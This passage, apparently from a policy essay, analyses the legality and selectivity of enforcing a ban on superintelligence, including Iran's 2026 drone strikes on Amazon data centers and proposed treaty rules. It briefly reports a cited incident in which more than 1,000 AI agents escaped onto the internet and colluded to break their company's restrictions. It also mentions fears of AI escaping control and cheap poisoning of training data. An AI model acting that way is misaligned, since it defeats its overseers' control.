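- Sovereignty may forbid harmful interference on another state's territory even without force or coercion. France treats this as a binding rule in cyberspace, but Britain does not.

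A government planning covert sabotage of data has a better legal argument than one planning an air raid, mainly because the rules on such sabotage are unsettled. A treaty would strengthen its position a little, because if the target had signed MIRI's draft treaty and broken it, another party could respond with countermeasures short of force.

A treaty of this kind could not legalize bombing a country that had not signed it, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter also override their other agreements. The parties could promise not to retaliate against each other, as clause 8 provides, but a country outside the treaty could still defend itself and ask others for help.

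That leaves the claim of self-defense in clause 1. The word "imminently" in clause 2 refers to work on AI, not to an attack, so the draft repeats the confusion between the two deadlines from the debates on Iraq and Iran. But its supporters have a better reply than those who bombed reactors had, because if a superintelligence could escape control as soon as it existed, the harm might come almost as soon as the project was finished.

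The UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, which does not include an AI developer's accident. A state facing "grave and imminent peril" can also plead necessity under international law, but the International Law Commission's 2001 articles say that this plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. A government convinced that extinction was near would probably attack anyway and hope to be forgiven. The lawful course would be to seek authorization from the Security Council, where either the United States or China could veto it.

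### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, apparently when a drone landed nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power. The Intercept (2026) called the strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March.

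On 31 March, Iranian state media named a dozen more American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and another drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain the next day, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026).

Iran was retaliating for the war, not trying to stop an AI project. But the attacks are relevant to MAIM, a proposal mainly about great powers, because a much weaker country hit an American company's data centers with cheap drones, and its enemies retaliated in kind within days. The damage also affected customers across the Middle East who had no part in the fighting.

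The legality of such attacks depends first on whether Iran had the right to use force in the Emirates and Bahrain, which had not joined the war against it. Even if it did, the law of armed conflict protects a data center as a civilian object unless the center makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A center that runs programs for an army can meet that test, and The Intercept notes how closely technology companies now work with armed forces. The attacker must still weigh the harm to hospitals, banks and others that depend on the same machines. American ownership does not make a data center a lawful target, so Iran needed evidence about what each building did in addition to its list of companies.

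A center that trains advanced AI would be a harder case than Amazon's. The law lets an attacker consider an object's intended future use as well as its present use, so a government could argue that the finished AI was meant for war, but it would need evidence of that intention. The fear that an AI might escape its makers' control is not such evidence, because the makers would not intend that to happen.

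## Whether a stigma against superintelligence would fall on weaker states only

Governments have not agreed that building a superintelligence is an offense, but campaigners and some legislators want them to. If they succeed, the nuclear cases are a reason to ask who would be punished, because governments mostly attacked the programs of hostile states when they could reach them and bear the consequences. An important difference is that nobody has a superintelligence yet, and the projects closest to one belong to the strongest states.

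### Who has called AI a threat to survival

Campaigners have tried to securitize superintelligence itself, whoever builds it. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, along with "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The first signers listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The signers addressed governments and the public and did not name any country as the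 threat.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar specifically blamed American companies when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders' office, Sanders objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The sponsors cited an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

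*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and likens this to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would be forcibly dissolved, which it calls the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors would rely on international agreements, work with allies and export controls to stop superintelligence abroad, and they do not mention sabotage or bombing. Congress has not passed the bill, so in the theory's terms it is still only a securitizing move. The measures are also more ordinary than the language, because legislatures routinely set prison terms.

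The Trump administration has instead placed the danger with non-state actors. During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Speaking of non-state actors rather than rogue states suited a negotiation with China, since neither government had to call the other the problem. Bessent also said Washington would use "US best practices, US values" to decide the way forward and then "roll those out to the world".

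In September the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to "AI" and the American one to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. This usage makes a stigma harder to establish in Washington, because campaigners want people to fear a word that the president now uses for an industry he wants his country to lead. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it.

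Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Bessent said in an interview that they agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and welcomed new limits on China's access to advanced chips. His warnings concerned who has the technology, not whether anyone should build it. So the two governments that could enforce a ban, which are the campaigners' main audience, have not accepted the campaigners' claim.

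### A dangerous technology or a dangerous country

People who see a technology as the threat tend to ask for rules that apply to everyone, whereas people who see a country as the threat tend to ask for military preparation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. "Catastrophic" appeared with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", whereas "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the contrast is large.

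Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver use the term "macrosecuritization" for treating a global danger as the central one and fitting narrower national fears around it. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy of this kind, which would protect humankind partly through mutual restraint. But *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that no such attempt has succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article on the history of the bomb, notes that leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Two decades later, governments settled for a treaty with two classes of state. Sears later argued that attempts at macrosecuritization tend to fail when great powers treat the danger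 as a matter of national security.

If an attempt of this kind fails, the fear could remain without the restraint, and a government might invoke human survival against a rival's project while exempting its own. Even people who want a universal ban can come to treat particular countries as the threat. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call for a prohibition that binds the United States as well as China. Yet they also say that countries have "a legitimate right to self-defense against countries that pursue ASI", or artificial superintelligence, which shifts the threat from the technology to a country. This shift is hard to avoid when a ban is enforced by force, because every data center is on some state's territory.

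### The selectivity argument

The argument that a ban would become a selective prohibition has four premises:

1. Governments come to treat the building of superintelligence as the act of an outlaw.
2. The leading AI powers define the act.
3. They control the body that certifies that a state has committed it.
4. An attacker can hit a weak state cheaply, but an attack on a leading power risks ruinous retaliation.

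If all four premises are true, sabotage and bombing would fall on weaker states while the leading powers' projects continued. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

A stigma on building superintelligence would probably hurt the leading powers first, because they are closest to building it. The Sanders and Casar bill would cover any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and American companies will build such a system well before a small country does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, but nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban adopted now would have no existing owners to exempt.

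That objection is strong only until someone builds a superintelligence. The first power to do so would have good reason to support a ban on building others. The 2025 statement would also lift the prohibition once there was broad scientific agreement on safety, and a leading power could claim that its own scientists had reached that agreement.

### Who would define and certify the offense

The leading powers may be unable to agree on a definition. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words occurred close together in official European Union, American and Chinese texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". The paper concludes that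 the three are regulating different things under the same name.

If so, each leading power might define the offense to suit itself and accuse the other's friends of it. But American and Chinese negotiators could disagree about what safety means and still agree on a maximum number of operations for a training run, as the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. Weaker states would then face a clear rule that they had no part in writing. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this mainly as a complaint about American chip controls. Pakistan was not a neutral party, since it is a founding member of a 29-country AI organization that China launched in July. But many other countries share its worry. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*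 (2026) cites a count of nearly 130 national efforts, in more than 50 countries, to build AI free of foreign control.

No international inspectorate for AI exists. The incident channel between the United States and China lets each government tell the other about an accident, but does not let either check what the other is training. Without an inspectorate, no international body could formally declare a weaker state guilty, but national intelligence agencies would still judge it, as in the raid on Syria. This would be no fairer to weaker states than a biased inspectorate, because the leading powers have the best intelligence agencies.

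### Who could be attacked

The premise about the risk of attacking a nuclear-armed state is the best supported of the four. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself and about to give that rival a decisive advantage.

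Force may be unnecessary against weaker states, because most of them import their advanced chips and the suppliers can refuse to sell. Leahy and Alfour would put export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, described in *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, would deny advanced chips to any country without laws against AI's existential risks. Withholding chips kills nobody, so a defender of the ban can fairly say that comparisons with Osirak are overdrawn. But the policy is still selective, because the countries that make the chips decide who gets them.

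The controls now in force do not fall only on weaker states, however. The American restrictions of November 2026 targeted China, the second of the two leading AI powers, and extended to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's hostility to Washington explains the restrictions better than weakness does, as hostility did in the nuclear cases.

Weaker states can also hit back, as Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centers showed, and cyber sabotage can be even cheaper than drones. Kurosaki cites researchers who showed that an attacker could have corrupted part of the training data for major AI models for as little as $60. A leading power with hundreds of data centers has more to lose from such attacks than a country with four. But it can also absorb the loss of a data center and respond on a scale its attacker can't match, so the threat of retaliation makes attacking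 a weaker state riskier, but not prohibitively so.

### The same training run in two countries

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and that a middle power and a leading power each secretly start a run of 10²⁶ operations. Each run would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months, based on the draft's figures for chip speed. The middle power owns 20,000 of these chips in four data centers, and the leading power owns two million in 200.

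The middle power's run uses half its chips, so its universities and companies would notice the shortage, and the foreign supplier has records of where the chips went. The leading power's run uses only half of one percent of its chips. Inspectors able to visit ten sites in each country would see all four of the middle power's, but ten chosen at random from the leading power's 200 would have only a 5 percent chance of including the right one. Spies would do better, but the leading power is also better at catching spies. Even honest inspectors would therefore catch the weaker state more often.

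Certification widens the gap between the leading power and the middle power. The leading power could use its seat on the draft treaty's Executive Council to block a surprise inspection of its own site, while the middle power would have no seat. Without a treaty, either power could say that its chips were serving customers and challenge anyone to prove otherwise, but an audience that already regarded the middle power as an outlaw would be less inclined to believe it.

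The responses to the two states would differ most. Foreign suppliers could stop selling chips to the middle power and stop repairing the ones it has. But denial works much better before a run than during one, because once a run has started the chips are already installed, and sanctions seldom change a government's mind within four months. Governments that took the danger seriously would soon discuss sabotage and air strikes against the middle power. With the leading power, they would probably send a message through the incident channel and perhaps attempt deniable sabotage. A rival might well start its own run.

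Some invented odds show how these differences multiply.

| Step | Middle power | Leading power |
|---|---|---|
| Others detect the run | 90% | 50% |
| If detected, a recognized body or enough governments declare a violation | 90% | 20% |
| If declared, someone stops the run by pressure or force | 80% | 10% |
| All three happen | 65% | 1% |

A middle power with a strong protector would do better than the table suggests. Washington would probably deal with an ally privately, as it did with South Korea's nuclear weapons program in the 1970s. The states most exposed to attack are therefore weaker states without a protector, a smaller group than people who make this argument usually assume.

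Selective enforcement would also make the world little safer. If there were ten prohibited projects, nine in leading powers and one in a middle power, and each had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 percent. Stopping the middle power's project would lower it to about 17. With nuclear weapons, a defender of unequal treatment could argue that the one state stopped was far more reckless than the rest. That argument is weaker for superintelligence if the main fear is that an AI will escape its makers, because the makers' competence then matters more than their government's foreign policy. A poor and hurried project might well take fewer precautions, but the incidents that Sanders and Casar cite happened at leading American companies, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the leading powers to lower standards further.

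### Rules that might make enforcement fairer

Leahy and Alfour propose that a ban take effect only after enough states have joined, so that no country has to disarm first. If those states had to include both the United States and China, nobody could enforce the ban on weaker states before it bound the leading powers. But either of the two could then delay the treaty indefinitely.

A limit on training operations would apply to every government, regardless of what others thought of its character. It would also need regular tightening as training gets cheaper. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost around $43,000 and now costs about $73. Whoever has the power to lower the limit could do so just after finishing their own training run.

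Inspectors could choose sites in proportion to their computing power. In the example, about 99 of every 100 visits would then go to the leading power, which is fair if risk is proportional to computing power. But ten visits would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any in the middle power, so inspectors would have to rely on other signs of cheating there. The leading power would also have to let foreigners into its most valuable laboratories.

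The treaty could take away an accused state's vote, or let a veto restore sanctions rather than block them, as the snapback clause in the Iran agreement did. But the permanent members accepted that clause for use against Iran, and have never accepted one that could be used against themselves. Other countries would also have to be willing to sanction an economy that many of them depend on.

A stricter rule would forbid a government to use force against a violation that it, or an ally it protects, is also committing. This would end the worst hypocrisy, but it could leave a dangerous project running if the only states able to stop it were guilty too. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone would find that intolerable.

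Leading powers have a selfish reason to accept at least one restraint. The African Union, which represents 55 states, holds that any unauthorized access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. The United States has avoided taking a clear position, and Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, partly because both want freedom to spy. Kurosaki points out that their stance leaves their own AI without clear legal protection against theft or corrupted training data. If they adopted the African Union's view, covert sabotage of a weak state's AI project would be as plainly illegal as sabotage of theirs. Enforcement would remain a problem, since China and Russia already promote sovereignty over computer networks yet are among the states most often accused of violating it.
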